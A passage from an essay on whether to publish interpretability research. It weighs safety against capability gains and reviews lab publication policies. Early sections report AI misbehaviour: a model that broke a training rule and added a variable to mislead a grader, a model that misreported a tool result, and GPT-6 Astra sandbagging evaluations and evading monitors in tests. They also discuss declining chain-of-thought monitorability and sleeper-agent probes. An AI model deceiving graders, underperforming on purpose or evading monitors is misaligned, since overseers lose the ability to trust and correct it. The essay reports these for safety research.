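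Another case is closer to the deception that Amodei said nobody could observe. Claude Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic shared only with selected partners, had to complete a training task without macros. It used one anyway and added a variable to its code indicating that it had not. Its written reasoning never mentioned a grader, but the explanations of its activations described the variable as a way to mislead one.

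The tool that exposed a possible deception also helped with ordinary product engineering. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The tool's explanations showed that the model had inferred from slight cues that the user's native language was Russian. This led the researchers to faulty training examples, in which the question had been translated into English but the answer had not. Hobbhahn and Chan had expected interpretability to speed up this kind of repair.

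### How much the explanations can prove

In the auditing game, auditors without access to the training data identified the hidden motivation in 12 to 15 per cent of attempts when they used natural language autoencoders. Without the autoencoders, they succeeded less than 3 per cent of the time, even with other interpretability tools. This is a large improvement, but at least 85 per cent of the audits failed. If each attempt had an independent 12 per cent chance of success, twenty attempts would have a 92 per cent chance of producing at least one correct answer, but auditors of a real model would not know which answers were correct.

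The explanations are often wrong. According to The Decoder, their general statements about a text's topic are right about 64 per cent of the time, but specific details such as quotations and numbers are right only 24 per cent of the time. Researchers can check these claims against the text, but they cannot check claims about a model's motives this way. They therefore look for themes that recur over several tokens and try to confirm important findings by another method.

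One audit shows why this is necessary. A rigged calculation tool gave Opus 4.6 the answer 492, but the model reported the correct answer, 491, without mentioning the discrepancy. The explanations referred to deception at the token where the model misreported the tool's result, but not at earlier tokens, so the researchers concluded that the model had registered the discrepancy but had not planned to deceive anyone. A separate method of tracing the computation confirmed that the model had worked out 491 before it used the tool, and had relied more on that answer than on the tool's result. An auditor who had read only the explanation at the token where the model misreported the result might have accused it of lying on purpose.

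The method also takes a lot of compute, because the verbalizer generates hundreds of tokens about every activation. At 300 tokens per activation, explaining just one layer of the model over a 10,000-token transcript would require three million tokens. Anthropic considers the method impractical for large-scale monitoring during training.

These results support Amodei's claim that partial interpretability can be useful, since a suspicious explanation gives an auditor something to investigate. They give much less support to the idea that interpretability can soon rule out deception, because an auditor who finds nothing suspicious has learned fairly little.

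### Written reasoning is becoming less reliable

Until recently, developers had an easier alternative to interpretability. Reasoning models write out a chain of thought, a series of intermediate steps, before they answer, and a person or another model can read it for signs of bad intentions. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, explains that the company made this its main way of monitoring models because a model has no direct incentive to hide anything in its reasoning if training judges only the outcome. OpenAI hid its first reasoning model's chain of thought from users mainly to avoid pressure to make the reasoning look acceptable.

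Fortune (2025) reported a warning from 40 researchers, including some from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta, that this view into models could disappear as they became more advanced. OpenAI found that this had begun to happen with GPT-6 Astra. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the model card, which describes a "substantial decrease" in monitorability compared with earlier models. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra has more control over its chain of thought than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers pushed Astra to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform in evaluations without detection, and it sometimes got past OpenAI's internal monitors on sabotage tasks.

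These were mostly tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade monitoring. The company found no sign of hidden messages in innocent-looking reasoning and considers Astra better aligned than Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. Fewer flags could mean less misbehaviour or weaker detection, and these are difficult to tell apart when monitoring declines. OpenAI also monitors what models do, so weaker detection is probably not the whole explanation. OpenAI nevertheless concluded that developers need auditing techniques that go beyond the chain of thought.

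Pachocki gives several reasons for the decline. Models increasingly mix reasoning with messages to people, other AI systems and tools. Developers have to supervise many of these messages, so they can no longer keep training pressure entirely away from the reasoning. Models have also become better at controlling their own reasoning and at solving problems without writing anything down.

New designs could make the last of these changes worse. Astra reportedly uses a looped transformer, which passes activations through the same layers repeatedly before producing a token, so less of the computation appears in the text it writes. Several safety experts told Fortune (2026) that they expected other companies to copy the technique and take it further, until nobody could read the reasoning at all. This worried them more than the effect on Astra itself. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher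 who now runs a forecasting organisation, urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry standard.

Pachocki hopes to repair chain-of-thought monitoring and combine it with monitors that have direct access to a model's activations. He does not expect a full explanation of how models work, and he compares the study of their mechanisms to neuroscience, which has explained many small parts of the brain but not what it does as a whole. His argument therefore supports research on activations, but not necessarily the full reverse engineering that would reveal the most useful algorithms.

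### Pachocki's proposal to limit development

By September 2026, OpenAI was discussing possible safety standards with outside organisations, Pachocki told reporters, according to Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026). On 22 November, in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, he proposed that developers agree on limits they would not cross until people's ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a concrete milestone, such as a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring.

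He would base the limits partly on perplexity, which measures how uncertain a model is about the next token. He reports that its logarithm on OpenAI's main test data fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. He expects further major capabilities to appear between 0.70 and 0.68, but does not know which ones. In that range, he also expects current auditing methods to work less well and models to recognise more often that they are being tested.

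Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, endorsed the proposal, but Pachocki did not name a first limit or a date, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development*. thezvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* points out two problems with using perplexity as the measure. It depends on the test data and on how a model divides text into tokens, so figures from different companies are hard to compare. It also misses what models gain after their initial training on text. For example, OpenAI's published figures show little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, although reasoning had made the later model far more capable. Pachocki acknowledges both problems and wants to use other measurements as well.

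If companies obeyed the limits, published insights could not push development past them, so publication would have a smaller effect on capabilities (*c* in the inequality above). But research that reached the milestone would allow development to resume, so interpretability would bring more powerful models closer just by making them easier to monitor. Supporters of the proposal could accept this acceleration if the milestone was demanding enough. A method that met the milestone but failed to detect deception in practice would remove the limit without making anyone safer.

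### The sceptics

Even if AI safety needs better monitoring, interpretability may not provide it. Charbel-Raphaël (2023), in *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, argued that whatever people wanted to do with interpretability, they could probably do better without it. When he later reviewed his claims, he still thought this one was basically right, because he could not name a mechanistic technique that beat ordinary methods at a practical task on a realistic model. He had become less confident that auditing models for deception with interpretability was infeasible, and instead claimed that doing so without it was currently much simpler.

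He wrote this assessment before Anthropic published natural language autoencoders, which partly address it because they did better than the alternatives in the auditing game, though on a model with a planted flaw. He also cited one possible exception, a company's report that sparse autoencoders had controlled a model's output more precisely than prompting or fine-tuning on a real coding task.

His objection to listing a model's features is harder to answer. Finding a feature for lying does not show that a model lies, since the feature may only help it recognise lies in what it reads. An autoencoder may also miss a hidden behaviour if the texts it was trained on never trigger that behaviour. Written explanations reduce the first problem because they can describe how a concept applies to the situation. Auditors can still miss hidden behaviours, though, because they can only explain activations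 they have collected.

Other sceptics look at how developers have solved actual problems. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Christopher Potts discusses a version of GPT-4o that flattered its users excessively. People noticed the problem in the model's behaviour, and OpenAI fixed it by changing the later stages of training and the standing instructions. As far as the public knows, nobody needed to find a circuit in the model. Goodfire's *On optimism for interpretability* replies that better interpretability tools might have helped OpenAI's expert testers, who had felt before the release that something was "off", to find a specific cause. This is plausible, but Goodfire sells such tools, and its argument relies on tools that OpenAI did not have.

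Potts, who works on interpretability, says that if his livelihood depended on judging a model's risks, he would rely mainly on a huge amount of adversarial behavioural testing. He would still invest in interpretability for the long term, because he expects behavioural tests to start failing as the stakes rise and situations become more adversarial. His disagreement with Amodei is therefore largely about timing. Newer evidence than his article, on test awareness and on Astra's reasoning, suggests that behavioural tests may start failing sooner than seemed likely in 2025.

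Simple probes complicate the dispute because they read a model's activations but don't require reverse engineering the model. Charbel-Raphaël was very surprised that probes could detect sleeper agents, models that researchers had trained to misbehave when they encountered a hidden trigger. He wanted to know whether probes would also work on a model that nobody had trained to be harmful. Their success is sometimes evidence against interpretability. But if probes do as well as sparse autoencoders, as the setbacks described earlier suggest they often do, developers may still need access to a model's internals, even if they don't need to reverse engineer it.

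Barez and colleagues distinguish "pragmatic interpretability", which chooses methods by how well they perform on proxy tasks (measurable stand-ins for a safety problem), from "ambitious interpretability", which aims at a complete understanding of a model's mechanisms. Nanda's team at Google DeepMind has turned towards the pragmatic approach. A pragmatic researcher would use a probe to detect deception if it worked better than a circuit analysis, even if the probe explained less. But a method that does well on the proxy task may fail on the real problem. Barez and colleagues believe that behavioural safeguards are not robust to deceptive models, but doubt that current mechanistic methods are good enough to replace those safeguards.

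If pragmatic methods are sufficient, safety depends mostly on the interpretability research that seems least likely to advance capabilities. Developers could then publish their probes for deception and withhold a deeper account of how models reason, with little loss of safety. But if safety requires ambitious interpretability, the research that most worries supporters of withholding is also the research most needed for safety.

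Richard Ngo, commenting on Charbel-Raphaël's post, considers it a mistake to judge basic research by applications that people can already describe. Nobody could have listed the uses of electricity before understanding it, and he sees interpretability as the best route to a principled theory of how neural networks work. This is a good reason to fund the research, but it makes the effects on capabilities equally hard to foresee. Charbel-Raphaël withdrew his earlier claim that useful interpretability would be too hazardous to publish, because he now thought even useful sparse autoencoders would probably do little for capabilities. But he also said he would not be very surprised if interpretability led to a new way of building AI that needed much less data.

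Kokotajlo preferred to prevent the problem through coordination, with developers choosing models that reason in readable text over designs that reason internally. Astra's reported architecture is a step toward the internal reasoning he warned against. Unless companies agree to the kind of standard he wants, the decline of written reasoning weakens the main alternative to interpretability and makes interpretability more necessary.

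### Needing a method does not mean publishing it

Even if safety depends on interpretability, that doesn't mean the methods must be public. Anthropic used natural language autoencoders to audit Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview before it published the paper and the code. Amodei's argument about deception would apply equally to a company that kept its interpretability methods secret.

In the inequality, a greater need for safety research raises *v*, the value of safety progress, but the benefit of publishing also depends on *k*, the share of that progress that survives withholding. Suppose a method brings safety forward by two months, and each of those months is worth ten months of delay. Publishing then adds the equivalent of ten months of delay if half the gain survives withholding, but only one month if sharing the method only within a trusted circle preserves 95 per cent of the gain.

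If a method is withheld from the public, the people who audit models still need access to it. A method known only to Anthropic could not help OpenAI audit Astra, but the companies could share it under a confidential agreement. Amodei goes further and encourages competitors, universities and independent researchers to work on interpretability, because he thinks a broader effort is more likely to succeed. The unreliability of behavioural tests is not evidence for that claim, which is about how research makes progress.

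Anthropic released its training code and trained autoencoders for several openly available models. By then a researcher named Chalnev had independently developed a closely related method, so withholding Anthropic's version would not have stopped the basic idea from spreading.

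## What withholding would prevent and what it would cost

A withheld result can still improve AI models. Other researchers may discover it, an insider may pass it on, or the laboratory that withholds it may use it in its own models. Any of these raises *q*, the share of the capability gain that happens anyway.

The value of *q* is easier to judge in months. Suppose publication would bring capabilities forward by twelve months, but the laboratory withholds the result and outsiders find it after three. They get the whole benefit three months late, so secrecy prevents a quarter of the gain and *q* is 0.75. The left side of the inequality, (1 − *q*)*c*, is the number of months the secret lasts, up to a maximum of *c*, so keeping this result secret for five years would delay capabilities by only twelve months.

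### Rediscovery and leaks

One secret in nuclear physics was short-lived, and another lasted longer. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, describe how the Polish physicist Joseph Rotblat noticed in 1939 that splitting uranium releases more neutrons than it takes to start the process, which makes an enormous explosion possible. At first he decided to tell nobody. He assumed that other scientists were doing similar experiments, and he was right. When war broke out, he feared that Germany would build a bomb and told colleagues, which started Britain's bomb project.

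The mechanism of the hydrogen bomb stayed secret until the late 1970s, when probably only four governments knew it. Staff at the magazine *The Progressive* then pieced it together and published it because they thought secrecy kept the public out of nuclear policy.

Interpretability looks more like Rotblat's situation. Anyone can download a capable model, and many groups are asking the same questions about it. Chalnev's independent version of natural language autoencoders shows how quickly two groups can reach a similar idea. But such examples come only from published results. If a laboratory has kept an important finding secret for three years and nobody else has found it, the public doesn't know, so the published record probably makes rediscovery look faster than it is. Similarly, there is no well-documented case of a withheld interpretability result leaking, but a quiet leak to a competitor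 would leave little trace.

The risk of a leak grows with the number of people who know. If each person has a 1 per cent chance of passing the result on in a given year, independently of the others, the chance of at least one leak that year is about 10 per cent with ten people and 63 per cent with a hundred. Enlarging a trusted circle therefore preserves more of the safety benefit (*k* rises) but makes the secret less likely to last (*q* rises).

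### When the secret-keeper builds models

An institute that trains no large models can withhold a result completely, but a company like Anthropic can keep it from competitors while using it to improve its own models. Before Anthropic published natural language autoencoders, its researchers had used them to help find the training examples that made Opus 4.6 answer in the wrong language. That was a minor fix, but a company could use a more valuable unpublished method the same way. If its models are among the strongest, private use alone advances the frontier, and withholding mainly stops competitors from catching up.

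Some people might welcome that. A commenter on *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous* pointed out that alignment research which also strengthens models could put safety-minded people in the lead. The commenter thought this would presumably reduce the overall risk, though never to zero, and would give those people all the responsibilities of a capabilities leader. But if private use of a method makes a model suddenly improve for no obvious reason, competitors learn that there is something to look for.

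In 2023, commenters on Hobbhahn and Chan's post discussed whether Anthropic's interpretability team serves the company's capability work. One observed that Anthropic published more interpretability research than anyone else but had made no commitment to avoid advancing capabilities. In their experience, a whole organisation's incentives predict behaviour better than one team's intentions. They thought the team was probably under a lot of pressure to produce insights that helped the rest of the company.

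Others disagreed. One objected to treating Anthropic as a single agent, since the interpretability team did not seem to be aiming at capabilities. Another would have been surprised if managers chose the team's research directions for their value to capabilities, and expected that the team had nearly full autonomy and that the company influenced it mostly through hiring and culture. The first commenter then described a subtler pressure toward capabilities research, since people like to do work that excites their colleagues, and at an AI company that work tends to improve capabilities. Another participant thought the team would be delighted to make networks much better understood but no smarter, but that the company was probably funding the research partly in the hope of a competitive edge.

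Nobody in this exchange offered evidence from inside the company. But for secrecy, the team's motives matter less than whether a rule binds the rest of the company. Once a finding is on an internal server, a colleague who trains models can use it, whatever its discoverers intended. Marking the document "internal" does not prevent this. Soares's proposed network would address the problem because its members promise not to use what they learn for capabilities.

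Private use can count towards *q*. Suppose a group that withholds a method gets 60 per cent of the capability gain by using it on its own models, and rediscovery elsewhere produces 30 per cent of the remainder. Then *q* is 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.3, or 0.72, and withholding prevents 28 per cent of the gain.

### Rediscovery by AI agents

AI systems that do research could make secrets much shorter-lived. The clearest evidence comes from a different field, the search for security bugs in Linux. Willy Tarreau, who helps maintain the kernel (the core of the operating system), wrote in a comment reproduced by Willison (2026) that reports to the kernel's security list had risen from two or three a week two years earlier to five to ten a day in 2026, most of them correct. He added that duplicate reports, in which different people using AI tools found the same bug, had never happened before and now arrived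 daily.

The kernel's developers have changed their rules in response. According to the Linux kernel's *Security bugs*, anyone who finds a bug with the help of AI must treat it as public, because several researchers tend to find such bugs at once, often on the same day. Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, called these bugs "pretty much by definition not secret", as reported in Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says AI bug reports have made the Linux security mailing*. The developers still ask people not to publish a reproducer, which is a working demonstration of the bug that could help attackers. This is a form of differential publishing, in which a finding is made public without the dangerous detail.

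Software bugs are easier to rediscover than most interpretability results. Everyone searches the same public code with similar tools, and a crash confirms a find. Outsiders cannot examine the weights of a proprietary model, and they have no equally clear test of whether a new way of thinking about attention is correct.

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), AI research agents devised training methods and data to reduce ten known problems in AI models, including deception and sycophancy. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had not optimised for, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. Giving the agents human researchers' ideas as a starting point did not improve the results, which suggests that withholding those ideas would not have held the agents back. But the agents could measure their progress on public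 benchmarks, and no benchmark exists for an insight that nobody has had yet. The human ideas may also have been ordinary, so the experiment is weak evidence of how well agents would do if a real breakthrough were withheld.

*MechRL* (2026) comes closer to reverse engineering. It uses reinforcement learning to train an agent that finds circuits. With its weights fixed, the agent recovered circuits for twelve behaviours it had trained on and also worked on behaviours it had not, without a fresh search for each. If this holds up on large models, keeping one more circuit secret will gain a laboratory very little time. The method for training the agent would be harder to rediscover than any single circuit the agent finds.

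After researchers find a circuit, they still have to work out what its parts do. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) gave this task to an agent based on Claude Opus 4.1. The agent received the components of a known circuit and 20 example prompts. In each round, it proposed three to five hypotheses about one component and chose experiments to test them. It took an average of 4.5 rounds per component. On six circuits that human experts had already analysed, its explanations were fairly close to theirs.

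Haklay and colleagues found reasons to distrust this result. The model seemed to have memorised the published answer for at least one circuit, and it could guess others from superficial clues. A simpler system that received a fixed set of experimental results and answered in one pass did about as well, so the agent's ability to design experiments apparently contributed little. These tests can't show how fast an agent would find something nobody had published. A withheld result would make a much better test because no model could have been trained on it. However, Opus 4.1 dates from 2025, and stronger models have since replaced it.

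The 2026 evidence supports a high *q* for familiar types of results that an agent can check easily, such as another circuit in an openly available model. It gives much less reason to expect rapid rediscovery of new concepts, which are the results that supporters of withholding worry about most.

### Recruits, errors and outsiders

People disagree about how many useful researchers publication attracts. James Payor liked Anthropic's early papers on transformer circuits but thought publishing them had probably been quite harmful, because they inspired architecture work such as Hyena. Neel Nanda replied that the papers had obviously helped by drawing many researchers into excellent work relevant to alignment. Payor preferred to recruit through workshops whose organisers choose the guests. Such workshops would reach people the organisers have heard of, but not someone unknown who might have read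 the papers and started experimenting at home.

An academic at the University of Melbourne made a different case for openness. Colleagues there already published many machine learning papers and would keep publishing regardless, so any who switched to interpretability would do less capability work. They would switch because the subject was interesting or prestigious, not out of concern about AI, and the academic admitted that they would be drawn to topics useful for both safety and capabilities. Even so, a closed field could hardly recruit them, because academic careers depend on publications.

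Secrecy also leaves mistakes uncorrected. In Haklay and colleagues' experiments, the agent's description of one attention head conflicted with a published one, which called it a "previous-token head", meaning it attends to the token just before the current one. When the researchers checked 150 ordinary texts, the head attended most to the previous token only 42 per cent of the time. The original label may have been wrong, or at least too simple, and they could question it only because its discoverers had said which head they meant. Even leading groups make such mistakes. Olah acknowledged, in a discussion with other researchers, that a bug in software he had written led him and his colleagues to misunderstand the induction heads in one of their papers.

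Publication doesn't guarantee that anyone will catch an error. Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026), in *The Story is Not the Science*, built an AI system that reads a piece of interpretability research, runs its code, tries to replicate the results and tests whether they extend to new cases. They applied it to 30 projects, ten by people and twenty by AI agents. More than 90 per cent had at least one problem with reproducibility, and 80 per cent had an inconsistency or a similar flaw. The system caught 67 of the 87 failures that human experts had identified and 51 others they had missed.

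Those percentages probably overstate how unreliable the research was, because some of the problems were as minor as a missing software package, and a project failed a check if the system failed it in any one of three runs. The system's judgements matched those of the human experts more than 80 per cent of the time when it could run the code, but only about 45 per cent of the time when it could not. Publishing a paper without its code, which looks like a reasonable compromise, may therefore prevent most of the error checking.

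The same technology could reduce the drawbacks of secrecy. A laboratory can run this kind of checking system on its own unpublished work, which would catch broken code and figures that do not replicate. The system would be less likely to find an assumption that everyone in the laboratory shares.

Withholding a method would hurt outside researchers the most. "Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability", a survey by Sharkey and colleagues, has authors from companies such as Anthropic and Google DeepMind, universities such as MIT and Northeastern, and organisations that evaluate AI models, such as Apollo Research and METR. A confidential agreement could give METR access to a withheld method for its audits. An agreement covering every university group and its changing students is much harder to imagine, and each new person who signed would raise the risk of a leak.

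Closed groups also repeat one another's work. On Linux's private security list, people reporting bugs couldn't see what others had already submitted. According to Tom's Hardware, maintainers spent their time sorting duplicates and pointing people to fixes that had been in the code for weeks. If interpretability labs hid their results from one another, they would have nobody to identify the duplicates.

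### Tools and insights

How much these losses matter depends on what successful interpretability would look like. In a comment on *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous*, 1a3orn imagined an interpretability package that every PyTorch user would routinely use, with an equivalent for the similar system JAX. Such a package would come from ten thousand small changes, each perhaps improving some quality by 10 per cent. Seven such improvements to the same quality nearly double it, and 24 multiply it by almost ten. A closed group with few users would hear fewer complaints and make fewer of these changes.

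1a3orn would accept six months of faster capabilities in exchange for such tools, though the six months is a figure of speech, not an estimate. If a month of safety progress is worth as much as a month's delay in capabilities, the exchange is good only if public tools lead to over six months more safety progress than a closed group would make with private tools. That could well be true of a package that thousands of developers use to find faults in their own models.

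Academic groups already depend on shared tools. Haklay and colleagues built their agent's experiments on TransformerLens, a public software library, and Bai and colleagues built their system on Scribe, a tool from Goodfire. Without these tools, both groups would have had to do much more work before they could start checking anyone's results.

The reply is that an insight, unlike a tool, does not need thousands of users to become useful. An insight such as "let the layer remember which token came before" fits in a sentence, and one engineer who hears it can build a new architecture around it. 1a3orn partly accepts this, granting that researchers could probably close the field without tremendous harm if one big insight were going to solve interpretability. Someone who agrees with both sides could publish the tools and withhold the insights.

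If a public package let thousands of engineers see how their models work, some of them would notice ways to make the models stronger, and most would have no obligation to keep them secret. Better tools also don't ensure that the systems built with them are easy to understand. As a participant in the 2023 discussion remarked, someone could build AGI out of well-understood components and still not understand the AGI.

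### The most optimistic group decides

When several groups hold the same result, withholding works only if all of them do it. Bostrom and colleagues call the resulting problem the unilateralist's curse. Suppose five laboratories have independently made the same discovery, and each wants only what is best for the world. Publishing would do harm equivalent to losing one month of safety progress, a value of −1. The laboratories don't know this value, and their estimates are −2.1, −1.4, −0.9, −0.6 and +0.3. The average estimate is close to the true value, and four of the five laboratories want to withhold. The fifth publishes because its estimate is positive, so the result becomes public anyway.

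None of the laboratories is reckless or biased. The trouble is that the highest of several honest estimates tends to be too high, and the highest estimate is the one that leads to action. In the paper's model, each of *N* groups sees the true value *V* plus a random error. If *F*(*x*) is the probability that the error is at most *x*, the probability that at least one group wrongly judges a harmful publication to be beneficial is

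1 − *F*(−*V*)^*N*.

Suppose publishing a result has a true value of −1, and groups estimate that value with independent, normally distributed errors that have a standard deviation of 1. A single group would mistakenly publish 16 per cent of the time. The chance that at least one group publishes is about 50 per cent with four groups and 82 per cent with ten. A laboratory that withholds a harmful result held by four others therefore has only about an even chance of keeping it from the public. Rediscovery increases the risk because it adds to the number of groups that have to agree to withhold the result.

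One remedy is for the groups to compare their reasoning, but this is difficult when the information is itself hazardous, and a laboratory with a secret usually doesn't know who else has discovered it. Another is for each group to require a margin of safety before publishing. If true values are as likely to be good as bad and estimates are fairly noisy, Bostrom and colleagues calculate that a group should publish only when its estimate exceeds 0.54 if there are two groups, and 1 if there are four. Under this rule, the laboratory in the example with an estimate of +0.3 would have kept quiet. The groups could also vote, or follow an existing institution. In 1974, American microbiologists agreed to pause research that recombined DNA from different organisms, and the pause held until a conference in February 1975 settled on guidelines.

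Bostrom and colleagues accept that progress has often come from people who ignored the majority, such as Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War although most colleagues with access presumably disagreed. They answer that people may remember the successes of such mavericks better than their failures. They also say that extra caution is a mistake where other pressures already discourage acting alone. In interpretability research, universities reward publication, so an academic group has more reason to be extra cautious about publishing than a company that already guards its research for commercial reasons.

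The unilateralist's curse can also work against openness. If five laboratories must all consent before a joint tool becomes public, the most pessimistic one can keep a useful tool private.

### Three worked cases

A participant in the 2023 discussion asked what researchers should do with a tool that could explain every circuit in a network in terms people easily understand. The person who answered strongly favoured publication otherwise, but found this case unclear. Publishing interpretability research is good mainly because it speeds up further interpretability research, and a tool like this would leave little of that research to do.

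We can use the inequality to compare this tool with an everyday finding. The numbers below are invented for illustration, and *v* is 1, so a month of safety progress is worth a month of capability delay. We also assume that outsiders who rediscover a result use it without publishing it. If they published it, safety researchers would benefit too, and *k* would rise along with *q*.

| Case | *s* | *c* | *k* | *q* | Delay from withholding, (1 − *q*)*c* | Safety gain from publishing, (1 − *k*)*s* | Decision |
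|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modest finding | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 1.0 | Publish |
| Whole-network tool | 6 | 12 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 8.4 | 1.2 | Withhold |
| Same tool, fast rediscovery | 6 | 12 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1.2 | 1.2 | Tie |

The modest finding helps safety twice as much as it helps capabilities, and sharing it only with a trusted circle could preserve just half of the safety gain. Publishing is therefore slightly better than withholding. Withholding would be better if the circle could preserve more than 65 per cent of the gain.

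The decision about the tool is much less sensitive to *k*. Even if secrecy eliminated the entire safety benefit, publishing would add only six months of safety progress and give up 8.4 months of delay. Someone who valued a month of safety progress at more than seven months of delay would still publish it. That view is not absurd for someone who believes AI will be catastrophic unless developers can inspect it.

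In the third case, the method stays secret for about five weeks instead of 8.4 months. Outside groups would have to search seven times as fast for that to happen, which AI agents might make possible if they become as good at interpretability as they are at finding bugs. Withholding and publishing then come out equal in the estimate, but a five-week delay hardly justifies the trouble of running closed channels, which favours publishing.

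Private use changes the second case too. If a leading developer kept the tool to itself and its own models got 60 per cent of the gain, as in the earlier example, withholding would delay capabilities by about 3.4 months, which is still more than 1.2 months. If they got 90 per cent, the delay would fall to 0.8 months and publishing would be better. A laboratory that intends to use such a tool fully in its own models therefore can't justify withholding it on the grounds that this would slow AI.

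Nobody can yet measure the inputs well. Years after H3, researchers still can't say by how many months the work on induction heads advanced language models, so estimating *c* before publication is even harder. There is no agreed unit of progress for *s*. Estimating *k* would require comparing a closed group with an open one working on the same problem, and nobody has run that comparison. The value of *v* depends partly on how dangerous AI is, which is disputed.

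The most promising input to measure is how long others take to rediscover a withheld result. A laboratory could deposit a sealed, dated description of each result it withholds and record when somebody else publishes the same thing. After a few dozen cases it would have a rough estimate of this delay, although it would miss every competitor who found the result and also kept it secret.

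## How researchers and laboratories decide what to publish

Researchers have to decide what to publish without good estimates of any of these quantities. A few organisations have adopted rules for the decision, which mostly specify who decides and what happens by default. The people involved still have to judge how dangerous a result is.

### Conjecture's three levels

Conjecture expected some of its staff to find ways to make AI more capable while they studied safety. Under its 2022 policy, every project was secret, private or public. Only people named on a list could know about a secret project, though the list could include outsiders if necessary. A private project could be shared with whole groups, such as the staff of Conjecture and of another safety organisation. The company wanted staff to use the private level sparingly because nobody could track exactly who belonged to such groups.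 A public project could be shared with anyone.

If an employee wanted to study how a language model stores facts, the project's leader would meet Connor Leahy, the chief executive and "infohazard coordinator". They would discuss what the project covered, what had already been written about it, who knew about it and who needed to know, and then choose a level of secrecy. Anyone could ask for secrecy, and Leahy had to justify a refusal. Any new project that could conceivably lead to capabilities progress was supposed to start as secret.

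Each secret project had an access document that listed its members and any facts they had agreed to share more widely. To add a colleague, a member first asked the project leader and then told everyone on the list, so that they could object. The coordinator settled objections and could veto even a unanimous choice. Where possible, members were to share information in conversation rather than in writing.

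Moving a project to another level required more agreement the further the information would spread:

| Change | Who had to agree |
|---|---|
| Secret to private | Every member of the project and the coordinator |
| Private to public | Every member, and a strong majority of trusted people outside the company |
| Private or public to secret | The coordinator and usually the project leader, after hearing the case for it |
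| Public to private | Nobody, because staff were to avoid this change |

Conjecture was considering Eliezer Yudkowsky and the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, among others, as outside advisers. A shorter version of its policy, *Information Hazard Policy* (2022), still requires outside approval but names no advisers. Staff were to be careful about making a public project secret, since the change could draw attention to the information.

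Conjecture kept the lists short because it calculated that if 30 employees each had a 95 per cent chance of keeping all its secrets, the chance that all 30 would do so was only 21 per cent. It designed the rules more to prevent accidental leaks than to stop spies. The company promised to be lenient about honest mistakes, but anyone who leaked a secret on purpose would lose their job, including senior managers.

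It also recognised that secrecy could be hard on employees, which the inequality does not account for. Many were young immigrants who socialised mostly with colleagues, and colleagues like to talk about their work. Two staff members volunteered to listen to people who were struggling with the secrecy.

One reader of the policy pointed out that a secret became harder to release as more people knew it. If each member independently has a 90 per cent chance of agreeing, a team of five will agree unanimously 59 per cent of the time, but a team of twenty only 12 per cent. Another reader worried that a busy coordinator would delay research by being slow to approve new members.

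A more basic complaint was that the policy described a process but hardly helped anyone decide whether a given idea was hazardous. It offered five examples, all about training networks faster: code, a new technique, a theory that leads to such a technique, and the news that Conjecture was using a known technique or was interested in one. These examples would probably not have covered the discovery of induction heads, which did not offer a way to train networks faster. The people who made that discovery could not have known that it would inspire new architectures. The policy's rule about projects that could conceivably advance capabilities would have covered it, but that rule covers nearly all research into how language models work.

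A process can still be useful without good criteria. If Bushnaq is right that nobody can tell in advance which insights will help capabilities, a longer list of examples would not have helped much. Keeping results secret at first at least gives people time to think. Leahy had given this reason for Conjecture's caution before the company released the policy. He had found hazardous information difficult to handle at EleutherAI, an open research community. He wanted publication to be a deliberate choice because nobody can undo it, but he did not want to make publishing as hard as possible. He added that even EleutherAI had never released everything.

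### Anthropic's review of each release

In early 2023, a forum user asked Anthropic how it decided which research to publish. As the user understood it, the company generally kept its capabilities research private and published the rest, but the user doubted that capabilities research was so easy to separate from other work. One example was reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. Anthropic considered this safety research, but it had also made language models far more useful as products. The other was Hyena, whose designers had just credited Anthropic's work on circuits. The user suggested that perhaps more interpretability research should stay private.

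An answer to the forum question *What organizations other than Conjecture have (esp. public) info-hazard policies?* quotes Chris Olah as saying that Anthropic does not consider any research area "blanket safe to publish". He said the company weighs the expected safety benefit of each release against the risk of accelerating capabilities, and has a formal review for difficult cases. He added that it would not be responsible to discuss in detail what Anthropic regarded as safe to publish.

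This is close to comparing *s* with *c*. Olah did not mention rediscovery or how much of the benefit a trusted circle could keep, though a reviewer may consider both. His reluctance to give details is understandable, since competitors could learn where to look from a list of the topics Anthropic considers dangerous. But without the criteria, outsiders can't check whether the company applies them consistently or whether commercial interests affect the result. Conjecture published its own rules partly so that people could hold it to them.

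Olah described the procedure as it stood in 2023, and Anthropic may or may not still follow it. A review weighing benefits against risks could have approved the later release of natural language autoencoders, but the release does not show that such a review took place.

In other comments, Olah gave a reason for openness that the inequality captures poorly. He hoped that interpretability might one day provide compelling evidence that AI is very dangerous, if it is. That evidence would have to persuade people outside Anthropic, including some with good reason to suspect the company's motives. A trusted circle could use a secret method to find the danger but would have trouble convincing anyone else. For this purpose, *k*, the share of the safety benefit that survives withholding, would be close to zero.

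### MIRI's nondisclosure by default

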